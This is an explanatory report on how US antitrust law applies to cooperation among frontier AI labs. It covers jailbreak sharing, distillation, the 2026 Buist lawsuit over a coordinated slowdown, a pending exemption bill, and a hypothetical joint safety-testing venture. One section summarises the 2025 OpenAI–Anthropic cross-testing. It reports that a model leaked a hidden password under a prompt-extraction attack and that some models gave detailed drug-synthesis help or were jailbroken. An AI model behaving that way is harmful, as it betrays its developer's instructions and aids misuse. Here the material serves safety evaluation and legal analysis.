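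Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan to set up a separate safety standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If they file under the Act, they will have to choose between filing as a standards organization and filing as a joint venture. One of the Chamber's experts recommended a standard-setting organization as a way to work within existing law, and Felstead suggests exploring whether an outside auditor of AI models could count as one. But filing as a standards organization could be a poor choice for the labs, because it would leave them exposed to treble damages, and a joint venture notification would protect them better.

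### Do the Forum's subjects fall outside the Act?

The Act does not exclude dangerous subjects, so members can study biological weapons or computer attacks as freely as they study computer chips. Its coverage depends on the type of information they exchange and what they agree to do with it.

Collecting and testing jailbreaks fits the Act's definition well, because it is research on how to make safeguards work. Results that show what a model can do are also research, but if Anthropic tells Google that an unreleased model can design a dangerous virus, Google learns something about Anthropic's next product. Section 2(b) lists marketing and distribution, but not technical abilities, among the subjects that competitors may not discuss. Anthropic can report the ability without giving a release date or a price.

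Threat reports fit the Act less well. A warning that a certain group is attacking AI companies through stolen accounts is more like police work than research. The Forum could argue that the reports are research information because it analyzes them to design better defenses. A plaintiff could answer that the members mainly want to stop the attackers, and that the Act covers research ventures, not groups that watch for threats.

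Some of the Forum's possible projects would fall outside the Act. A promise that no member will release a model above a certain level of risk restricts what the members sell, so section 2(b) would exclude it even if the members had good motives. By contrast, comparing how each lab decides whether a model is safe enough to release is an exchange of methods.

None of this is a good reason not to file. The Forum could notify the agencies about its work on jailbreaks and evaluations, and accept that a conversation about releases would carry the full antitrust risk. The exclusions do make a notification less valuable, because it would not cover the conversations that worry the lawyers most.

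### Would a notice reveal too much?

A filing would give the public very little information that the Forum has not already published. The Forum lists its six members on its website, and its progress update describes the information exchange in more detail than the MLCommons notice describes benchmarking. The notification itself is confidential, and even so the Forum would not have to include any jailbreaks in it.

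Consortia in more secretive fields file routinely. The Federal Register printed a notice for the Information Warfare Research Project Consortium one page before the notice for MLCommons. It lists the consortium's new members by name and city, including the defense technology companies Saronic Technologies and Scout AI. The Defense Industrial Base Consortium reported membership changes on October 18, 2024, and its notice has the same standard wording about limiting plaintiffs to actual damages as everyone else's. If defense contractors can file, fear of exposing secrets does little to explain why the Forum might not.

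A more plausible worry is that filing would attract attention. Justice Department staff would read about regular private exchanges among some of the world's largest technology companies and might open an inquiry. The notice could also produce headlines about AI companies seeking protection from antitrust law, which would be unwelcome to an organization that does not lobby and wants to be a trusted source of facts. But the Forum has already told Congress publicly that antitrust law affects its work, so a notice would not be the first sign of concern. Several of its members are also named in other ventures' notices, and this has attracted little interest.

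### Is there too little to protect?

Perhaps the Forum's lawyers think nobody will sue. Most people affected by the information exchange benefit from it. When one lab tells five others about a jailbreak, the public gets safer models, and it is hard to name a customer who pays more as a result.

A frontier lab outside the Forum has the most obvious complaint. If a hospital chain canceled a large contract because the lab's model was still vulnerable to attacks that the six members had learned to block months earlier, the lab could allege that the members had kept it out of an exchange it needed to compete. In 1984, Congress described this kind of exclusion as one of the dangers. The lab would have trouble proving that it lost the contract because of the exclusion and not its own engineering. The plan to share with outside companies should weaken the claim further.

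But filing is so cheap that even a tiny risk would justify it. In the earlier example of a competitor with a $100 million loss, a notification saved the defendants about $178 million after five years. Assume that the Forum would spend $20,000 a year on lawyers to stay current:

$20,000 ÷ $178 million ≈ 0.00011

The filing pays for itself if the yearly chance of losing such a case is above about 1 in 9,000. The cost would probably be lower than $20,000 in most years, because the Forum had the same six members in March 2025 and June 2026 and so would have had no arrivals or departures to report. Over those 15 months, MLCommons sent the agencies at least four letters to report changes in its membership.

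So low expected damages alone cannot explain the missing notice, but they can if the companies also wanted to avoid attention. A company might reasonably decline even cheap insurance if applying for it invited questions from the authorities. Low expected damages are also a convincing explanation if nobody at the Forum ever did this calculation.

### Does the 2015 cybersecurity law make a notification unnecessary?

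Where it applies, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers more protection than the cooperative research act. Under the 2015 act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain cybersecurity information, or help each other, for a cybersecurity purpose. They do not have to write to the Justice Department to get this exemption.

Some of what the Forum shares looks like ordinary cybersecurity information. If hackers try to steal a model from one member, that member can describe their methods and network addresses to the others, and a lawyer would look to the 2015 law first. The law offers less protection for a report that a model can help design a pathogen, because no one has attacked a computer system. A jailbreak falls between the two, because it defeats a safeguard but the attacker may only be asking a chatbot a forbidden question. Schnabel and Crane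 say that the 2015 law does not cover the current set of AI risks, which is fair for the set as a whole but a little too sweeping for attempted theft. Congress also gave the law an expiry date and has had to extend it, so members who rely on it need to check that it is still in force.

The Forum's members may therefore feel adequately protected for part of their work, though this is an inference. That protection would not cover their exchanges about dangerous abilities, which are the Forum's most distinctive work.

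The history of the 2015 law points to lawyers' caution as an explanation. Companies in 25 industries, from banking to health care, set up centers for sharing cybersecurity information after a presidential directive in 1998, and antitrust officials repeatedly reassured such groups. Lawrence (2023), in *Soft on Crime*, argues that the agencies' 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity merely repeated earlier guidance, including a 2000 business review letter to an electric power research group. Yet some companies still hesitated to share, and Congress passed the law the following year. If lawyers were that cautious after three rounds of official encouragement, a limit on damages would probably not have satisfied them either, because they wanted to hear that the conduct was legal.

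### What members have not discussed

The clearest evidence that antitrust law affects the Forum concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Companies often use it legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. The Forum worries about competitors, especially in China, that use false accounts to query American models on a huge scale and train their own models on the answers. The copy acquires many of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

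Meserole raised the problem at the June 2026 hearing in reply to Representative Vince Fong of California. He estimated that foreign models now match American capabilities after four to six months, down from 12 to 18, and he thought distillation was partly responsible. Distillation is difficult to stop because a distiller can divide its questions among several providers, so each provider sees only some of the traffic.

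Members had to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). They had not discussed how to counter it. In his written statement, Meserole asked for guidance on what security information companies may share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

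This seems to conflict with the press coverage. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Forum on how to prevent such attacks. The two accounts are compatible if the companies exchange signs of distillation and then respond separately. Where they differ, Meserole's is the better evidence, because he runs the Forum and was testifying under oath. The White House had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, so the administration did not want the silence he described.

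His testimony is good evidence of how the members behave, but weaker evidence of what the law requires. Antitrust is a convenient explanation for companies that may have other reasons not to cooperate. Schnabel and Crane, who think antitrust fears are a central cause, acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also play a part.

A notification would help with some of the missing conversation about "countering" distillation, because that can mean engineering. Members could compare tools that recognize suspicious questions, or test ways to make a model's answers less useful for training. The Act covers the development and testing of engineering techniques in almost those words.

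Countering distillation can also mean refusing customers together, and the Act is of little use in that case. Suppose a startup sends three labs millions of similar questions to test a medical product. One lab mistakes this for distillation and shares the account's details with the other two, and all three cut the startup off. The startup loses $20 million before they restore its access.

If each lab looked at the evidence and decided for itself whether to block the account, a notification describing the detection work could limit the startup's damages to $20 million plus interest. The labs would have to show that they reasonably needed to exchange details about a customer, which is easier if they share technical traces of the account and leave out what the customer pays. But if the labs had agreed in advance that all three would block any account that one of them reported, they would have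 restricted the provision of their services. Section 2(b) excludes that agreement, so the startup could claim $60 million whether or not the labs had filed.

Companies that make DNA to order did reach an agreement of this type. Five of them realized at an FBI conference in 2009 that they had no adequate way to keep dangerous sequences from the wrong buyers. As Lawrence recounts, they adopted a common procedure for checking each customer and order, and their group came to include about 80 percent of the world's manufacturers. In 2017 they added a rule against producing certain DNA from the smallpox virus. Lawrence presents the group as one officials encouraged despite the antitrust questions it raised.

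The DNA companies partnered with the FBI from the beginning and were screening for weapons. AI companies that block distillers would also be protecting their own sales from cheaper copies, so a court would have more reason to doubt their motives. A business review letter would suit such an agreement better than a notification, because the Forum could describe the proposed blocking rule and ask the Justice Department whether it would sue. The department's answer would not bind a private plaintiff, but it would address the legal question that has kept the members from talking.

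## The 2026 lawsuit and bill on slowing AI development

The Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing distillation. In September 2026, however, the leaders of four competing AI companies publicly endorsed a proposal to slow AI development, and six days later four of the companies' customers sued.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, in the federal court for Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are from Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

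The plaintiffs make a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are restricting output and quality (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

Most of their evidence is public. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for "industry-wide coordination" to limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Within about an hour Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed and committed his company to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and connected it to a standards body he had proposed in July. Two days later Altman said that AI progress "should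 be slower than it otherwise could be".

In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives have met regularly in private since then. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together for several weeks.

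Amodei gave the plaintiffs another argument by asking the government for a narrow antitrust waiver in his essay. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat this request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and treat going ahead without a waiver as proof of intent. This reading is hard on Amodei, since a careful company would also ask first. Altman's reply is also ambiguous, because when he wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", he could have meant writing safety standards rather than holding back models.

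The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and praising a competitor's essay isn't obviously one. Their case against SpaceXAI looks the weakest, because Levine's account names no SpaceXAI executive among the July signers and Lehane's confirmation covered three other companies. The working group is more promising evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses yet, but if the judge lets the case proceed, they can demand the group's records.

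### What a slowdown costs a subscriber

Subscription prices did not go up, but the plaintiffs say that subscribers pay for the best available models and for steady improvements, so the same monthly fee buys less if the companies agree to improve them more slowly. They call the difference a quality-adjusted overcharge.

Suppose 10 million people each pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that a slowdown made the service worth $2 a month less for a year:

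10 million × $2 × 12 = $240 million

Trebling would raise that to $720 million, so a notification that covered the conduct would save the defendants $480 million before interest. The $2 figure is difficult to estimate because a jury would have to compare the models on sale with better ones that nobody built.

The plaintiffs concede that the agreement had not yet affected the companies' products when they sued. They argue that a court should stop it because it had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release products. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

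The four companies did not immediately answer her request for comment. By early October the plaintiffs had served all of them, and none had responded in court. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. A news search found no report of what they filed. The court has scheduled a first case conference for December 23, 2026, and has not certified a class.

### Was there an agreement to notify?

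Only a party to a written agreement to form a venture can file a notification. The essay and the replies are in writing, but they create no venture. The July statement is a signed request for the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, not a contract among its signers.

The working group is the most likely source of a suitable document. Companies that meet regularly often sign at least a confidentiality agreement. One that also described joint research might qualify, but no such agreement is public.

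A notification would also have complicated the defendants' most natural defense, which is that they never agreed to slow down. To claim detrebling, they would have had to point to a written agreement among competitors, and the plaintiffs would have read it closely for anything about pace. This would be manageable if the agreement covered only safety tests, but disastrous if it limited how fast the companies could develop AI.

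### Why section 2(b) excludes a slowdown

Even a signed and promptly notified agreement to slow down would have fallen outside the Act, because several of the exclusions in section 2(b) apply to it. Agreeing to release models later restricts the provision of a product or service, and agreeing to train new models more slowly restricts the labs' participation in research outside the venture. The Act allows restrictions on outside research to prevent misappropriation, but not for safety.

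The labs could still protect some of the work around a slowdown. Jointly developing a way to check whether a competitor has stopped a training run is research, and so is developing a shared test for dangerous abilities. If the three companies spent the summer on such work, a notification could have covered it, but would not have covered a promise to stop training after a failed test.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that combines the two. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They investigate and reduce the danger, and resume once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

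The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is small, because section 1 requires an agreement. A formal contract to pause could be per se illegal as a restriction of output. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with an auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. If a court treated the separate contracts as one arrangement among the labs, it would probably apply section 2(b) too.

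Labs will trust a pause more if it has firm commitments, inspections and penalties, but those features also make the agreement easy for a plaintiff to prove.

If the Act excludes their conduct, the labs also lose its guarantee of the rule of reason, though that rule might not protect them anyway. Felstead cites the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*, which rejected the argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger public safety. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company would be relying on an exception that no court has yet made.

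### Six days from essay to lawsuit

Detrebling applies only if the plaintiff sues after the notification takes effect, and these plaintiffs sued quickly. If the companies had notified the agencies on the day of the essay, their protection would have begun by October 12. Earlier publication of the notice probably would not have helped, because even MLCommons's fastest notice took 13 days to be published.

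The companies needed to file by about August 18 to be sure of protection by September 18, which was possible if the working group had signed an agreement in July. A venture that announces its plans to millions of customers has less time to file safely than the full 90-day period, even though Addamax was slow to sue.

If a court somehow treated the September 12 exchange as a written agreement, the companies would have until December 11 to notify the agencies. Notifying them could limit damages in later suits by other customers, but only for conduct the Act covers. It would not limit damages in *Buist*, and it would not affect the injunction the plaintiffs want in any case.

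### The bill of July 23, 2026

Two months before the lawsuit, members of both parties had introduced a bill that would permit some agreements to slow down. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks sponsored it in the Senate, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers the potential for AI to do any of six things:

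1. Fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or of a company one of them controls, through theft, distillation or secret development that significantly threatens national security.
2. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
3. Disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health and safety.
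4. Substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut down the AI.
5. Improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. Be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance about a covered risk without telling the government. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, if they first sent the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a letter describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

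The second exemption is broader than the sponsors' publicity suggests. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a press release from Schiff's office, mentions delaying or limiting the "deployment" of high-risk models, but the bill also covers their development and training. Most of the release is about stopping Chinese distillation, and a reader could easily miss that the bill would allow a joint halt to research.

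A company that claims either exemption would have to prove, on the balance of the evidence, that it acted in good faith and exclusively to deal with a covered risk, though other purposes could account for an "insubstantial part" of the action. A company that receives information would also need internal controls to limit its use for anything else. An engineer could call a competitor about a new danger without first having a contract, which isn't possible under the Act's filing process, but lawyers would need to set up the controls beforehand.

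The Attorney General could seek an injunction if a company failed to prove its case. Even if companies had acted in good faith, the Attorney General could stop them by showing that their cooperation was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. This is a sensible precaution, because the text would otherwise let labs agree to do less safety testing if they sincerely believed that doing so helped.

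The advance letter is a weak check. The bill sets no waiting period, so companies could begin a delay the same day they send the letter. They would not need approval, the delay could last any length of time, and the public would never see the letter. The bill's exemption for sharing information excludes conduct such as price fixing, market allocation and boycotts. Those exclusions do not apply to coordinated delays, so a court would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test to catch the same abuses.

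That difference matters for distillation, as in the earlier example of the startup that three labs wrongly cut off. Under the bill, the labs could share technical details of the startup's account, but blocking it jointly might count as a boycott. They would do better to treat the blocking as a limit on the use of AI and send an advance letter. If they then proved that they had honestly been trying to stop Chinese distillation and had no other purpose, the startup would get nothing, whereas today it could claim $60 million.

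### How the bill compares with the Act

| | The Act | The 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the filing | The Justice Department and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division, for coordinated delays only |
| When | Within 90 days of a written agreement, and within 90 days of each change in members | Before a coordinated delay begins |
| What the public sees | The members' names and a general description | Nothing |
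| What it protects | Joint research and production within the notification's scope | Sharing information about six AI risks, and delays meant to reduce them |
| Agreements to slow development or release | Section 2(b) excludes them | The bill allows them after an advance letter |
| What a private plaintiff can win | Actual damages, interest and costs, or an injunction | Nothing if the companies prove the exemption, and treble damages if they don't |

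A venture that files under the Act knows roughly what it could owe if it loses an antitrust suit. Under the bill, the companies in the subscription example would owe either nothing or $720 million, depending on what a judge or jury thought of their motives. Because they would have the burden of proof, they might litigate for years before finding out which.

The September statements show how hard that proof could be. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A plaintiff would quote this as evidence of a commercial purpose. Anthropic could answer that it wanted to slow down for safety, and that Amodei was only explaining why it could not do so alone. That answer is reasonable, but the companies would have to persuade a jury that had also heard how much money they saved. They would also have to tie the slowdown to a specific risk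 in their letter. AI that improves itself beyond human control would qualify, but a general wish for slower progress might not.

The bill would not rescue the *Buist* defendants. It is not law, and they sent no advance letter.

### Progress in Congress

Both versions of the bill were referred to committee on July 23, the last action found for either. The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), and the House version, H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Those records date from July and August, so the committees may have acted since.

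Supporters also tried a faster route, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in the bill earlier in 2026. The word "sought" in the headline suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the exemption had dropped out by mid-September.

Latta offered similar language in the House, probably for the same defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have let companies exchange information to coordinate "strategies" for delay. The July bill also protects the agreements themselves.

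### Who wants an exemption

Google endorsed the bill and is the only *Buist* defendant on the sponsors' list of supporters. Other supporters include the America First Policy Institute, a center for sharing security information among health care companies, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that companies protected from lawsuits would "lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument even if antitrust law is partly an excuse.

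In Just Security, Schnabel and Crane make the most detailed case for coordinated delays. A lab can slow distillation by first releasing a powerful model only to trusted partners. But if several American labs have similar models, a Chinese developer needs access to just one of them, so the restriction works only if the labs act together. They also cite an executive order that asks for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. A lab that wanted to allow a longer review might hesitate to give its competitors a head start, and an agreement among the labs would remove the problem.

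Both examples are narrower than a general slowdown. An agreement to give officials 60 more days with a model has a clear end and involves a government body. Congress could permit such agreements without letting labs agree among themselves to stop training, and a narrower bill might attract fewer opponents.

### Who distrusts it

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The headline indicates that the administration suspects them of trying to keep competitors out. President Trump has separately rejected calls for AI regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

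The suspicion has some basis. A slowdown among the leading AI companies would save them enormous sums, and they could write safety rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. But a slowdown would also give outsiders time to catch up. It would protect the leaders from competition only if outsiders had to slow down too, so the terms of any agreement matter more than the leaders' support for it.

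Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. He and Schiff both sit on the Judiciary Committee, which has the Senate bill.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and argues for structuring safety talks without one. Current law allows much of this. Labs can publish their test results, compare methods and then decide separately when to release. But separate decisions do not solve the problem of a lab that would slow down only if its competitors did.

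### Leaving the law as it is, or asking a state

Among the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts who opposed an exemption, one thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, and pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public. A third, who wanted guidance, warned that safety benefits should not be weighed against harm to competition at all, partly because of the *Professional Engineers* decision.

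That warning weakens the case for leaving the law alone. If a court may not count safety in favor of an agreement, the rule of reason can't do much to protect a pause whose only benefit is safety. Existing law looks adequate for shared research and testing, but it gives the labs little protection for a binding pause. They could do little more than hope that nobody sues, and *Buist* has already been filed. Agency guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

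Feldman, Xiao and Dagher proposed in September 2026 that a state authorize a pause in AI development. Under a long-standing Supreme Court doctrine, private companies can escape federal antitrust liability if a state clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises the result. In principle, a state such as California could authorize a pause without an act of Congress, and officials it appoints, rather than the labs, would decide when the pause starts and ends. But the officials would have to understand frontier models well enough to overrule the companies, and it is doubtful that one state could authorize a slowdown in products that the whole country buys.

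Felstead thinks a federal mandate would be the cleanest solution but the least likely option in the near term. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at specified danger thresholds, the labs would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with each other.

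## A joint safety-testing venture between frontier labs, worked through

Frontier labs can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and neither promised to delay or withhold a product.

### The 2025 exercise

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, four of the models behind ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). Each company used tests it had written for its own models, with very few changes. OpenAI accessed Claude through a public API, as paying developers do. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

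Claude did best at following its developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, OpenAI put a password in the model's hidden instructions and tried to trick it into revealing the password. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on one version. In another example, Opus 4 identified the trick and concluded that it should not reveal the password, but then printed it while comparing it with the user's message.

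Claude was easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. It refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. In tests for scheming (deceptively pursuing a goal), o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

In Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for synthesizing drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). No model appeared seriously misaligned.

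These results came when the public was already using the older models. OpenAI published its half on August 27, several weeks after launching GPT-5. If Anthropic had found the drug instructions before release, OpenAI could have fixed the problem first.

Nobody outside the companies knows why they left out unreleased models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, raises the possibility that they feared attention from regulators. Ordinary rivalry would explain the choice equally well, because a competitor that tests an unfinished model learns how good the next product will be. Relations between the two companies were also strained. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in 2025, though it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations (The Decoder, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract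 breach*).

Antitrust fears have not stopped all sharing of unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic gave Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud company and others a preview of its Mythos model so that they could find flaws in their own software. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, a letter from a free-market advocacy group, describes the program and cites antitrust experts who think it risks violating the Sherman Act. Only Anthropic shared a model, however, and the program was not meant to evaluate it.

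A second round of mutual testing between OpenAI and Anthropic is realistic. The two companies came close to an agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

### A venture of three labs

Suppose three invented frontier labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, want to go further than the 2025 exercise. They sign a contract to write safety tests together and to test one another's models before release. The testers work over a remote connection, so an unreleased model never leaves its developer's computers. The labs publish their methods for anyone to use.

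A notice about the venture might describe it like this:

> The parties to the venture are Alder AI, San Francisco, CA; Birch Labs, Seattle, WA; and Cedar Research, New York, NY. The general area of planned activity is cooperative research on the safety of general-purpose AI models. The parties will (a) develop tests that measure whether a model can help cause serious harm or can escape human control; (b) run the tests on one another's models, before and after release; (c) exchange and analyze the results, along with technical reports of safety failures; and (d) publish the test methods, except for details that would help an attacker. Each party will decide independently whether and when to release its models.

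A fourth lab, Dogwood, joins in June. The calendar might look like this:

| Date | What happens | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2027 | Alder, Birch and Cedar sign | The 90 days for filing begin |
| January 19 | They send the notification to both agencies | The 30 days for publication begin |
| February 18 | The 30 days run out | Detrebling applies to suits filed after this date |
| March 9 | The notice appears, 49 days after filing | The public learns who the members are |
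| April 12 | The 90 days run out | The labs could have filed as late as this |
| June 1 | Dogwood signs | The 90 days for reporting it begin |
| June 8 | The labs send a supplemental notification | The 30 days for publication begin again |
| July 8 | The 30 days run out | Dogwood has protection by now at the latest |
| August 30 | The 90 days for reporting Dogwood run out | After this, an unreported Dogwood would endanger everyone's protection |

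The labs gain a lot by filing in the first week. If they waited until April 12, a plaintiff could sue for treble damages as late as May. They have no reason to postpone testing, because the limit on damages covers earlier conduct once it takes effect. They should postpone the press release until then, though. The *Buist* plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay, and a public launch on January 12 would leave more than five weeks for someone to sue before the limit applies.

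### Sorting the venture's activities

The table applies the Act's own words, from sections 2(a)(6) and 2(b), to seven things the labs might do together.

| Activity | Inside the Act? | Statutory words |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a shared test suite | Inside | "the development or testing of basic engineering techniques" |
| Pooling test results | Inside, if the results are technical | "the collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information" |
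| Sharing incident reports | Doubtful | The same words support it, but the Act excludes details of "sales" or "distribution" that are "not reasonably required" |
| Giving access to unreleased models | Doubtful, but probably inside if voluntary | "experimentation" supports it, but the Act excludes agreements to "require the sale, licensing, or sharing" of outside products |
| Exchanging release dates | Outside, unless the testing needs them | Information about "marketing, or distribution of any product" |
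| Setting common release thresholds | Doubtful as published advice, outside as a commitment | Conduct "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" the "provision" of a product |
| Requiring a lab to withhold a failing model | Outside | The same words as for release thresholds |

Felstead agrees about the easy cases, concluding in his 2025 paper that the Act would probably cover labs that design and test attack exercises together or exchange technical benchmarks. He also cites the Act's reference to the experimental production and testing of "models". In 1984 Congress presumably meant physical prototypes, but an experimental AI system seems close enough.

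Access to unreleased models is the main reason for the venture, but it fits awkwardly with the statute. Section 2(b)(3) excludes agreements that require members to share products developed outside the venture, unless the requirement prevents misappropriation. Alder built its model before and outside the venture, so a clause requiring Alder to submit every new model for testing would fit the wording of that exclusion. The labs could avoid this problem by letting each developer decide which models to submit.

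A plaintiff could still rely on section 2(b)(2), which excludes conduct "otherwise involving" the provision of a member's product. Read literally, that might include lending a model to a tester. But a literal reading would also exclude much ordinary joint research, in which companies bring existing technology to a shared laboratory. The Act protects proprietary information that members contribute, so Congress expected them to contribute some. A court would therefore probably read "provision" to mean supplying customers.

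**Results that reveal a delay.** Suppose Birch finds that Alder's next model gives useful help with a pathogen. If Cedar sees the result, it can guess that Alder will miss its launch date, even though nobody has mentioned a delay. Cedar might then spend an extra month on its own model because it no longer expects competition. Felstead notes more generally, in a footnote, that access to an unreleased model may let a competitor infer sensitive information about the market.

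The labs could send a failed test result only to the model's developer until the model is released, then share it with the other labs. Cedar would then learn more slowly about a flaw that its own model might share. For the most dangerous flaws, Birch could send Cedar a description of the attack without saying whose model failed. With only three labs, Cedar would often guess correctly, but it would have less evidence. The labs could also separate their testers from the staff who set prices and release dates.

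A useful incident report might describe the prompt that defeated a safeguard, the model's response and the fix, all of which are research findings. Testers rarely need commercial information such as the customer's name, the size of the contract or the number of subscribers who left afterward. A standard form with no space for such details would work better than a general warning.

The labs can study which test scores predict real harm and publish what they find. They could even recommend a threshold score above which a developer should investigate. If each lab then decides for itself whether to follow the recommendation, the research looks protected and the decision involves no agreement. But if all three promise one another to follow it, or complain when one of them ignores it, a plaintiff will argue that they agreed to a rule.

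Many industries write their own safety rules. Hovenkamp (2026) observes in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* that if punishing harmful products afterward worked well enough, it would be hard to explain why so many organizations set standards in advance. That supports having a threshold, but it doesn't bring a binding threshold within the Act's definition of a joint venture.

**The duty to withhold.** As with any agreed pause, section 2(b) excludes a contract that makes Alder keep a failing model off the market or stop training similar ones, so the labs should leave both terms out. Alder can still promise the public in advance that it will not release a model that fails, as long as it does so on its own.

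### A company that sells safety tests

The most likely plaintiff may be an independent supplier of safety tests, rather than a customer or a rival lab. Suppose a company called Elm sells such tests to all three labs. Once the labs have a shared suite, they stop renewing Elm's contracts, and Elm loses $15 million. Elm alleges that the labs agreed to drive it out of business.

If each lab simply preferred the new tests, Elm would have a weak case. If it still won, the notification should limit its award to $15 million plus interest, because writing and using the suite was the venture's stated purpose. But if the contract barred members from using other tests, it would restrict their participation in other research, and Elm could claim $45 million.

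An exclusive suite would also be bad for safety, because labs that all use the same tests will miss the same flaws. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's less conventional scenarios in 2025, including ones about whistleblowing and bizarre behavior, were valuable because they differed from OpenAI's own priorities. It also said that more standardization would make later rounds easier to run. The venture can get both benefits if it shares a basic suite and encourages members to keep their own tests.

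### How much to say

The draft notice is fairly specific, and the labs might prefer narrower or broader wording. The wording matters most in the confidential notification, which determines what is protected.

A narrow version might describe tests of whether text models help users make biological weapons. It would clearly protect those tests but would not cover a test of whether an AI agent can break into a bank. The labs would have to send a supplemental notification before they could count on protection for that test. If the notice used the same words, the public would also learn which danger worried the labs most.

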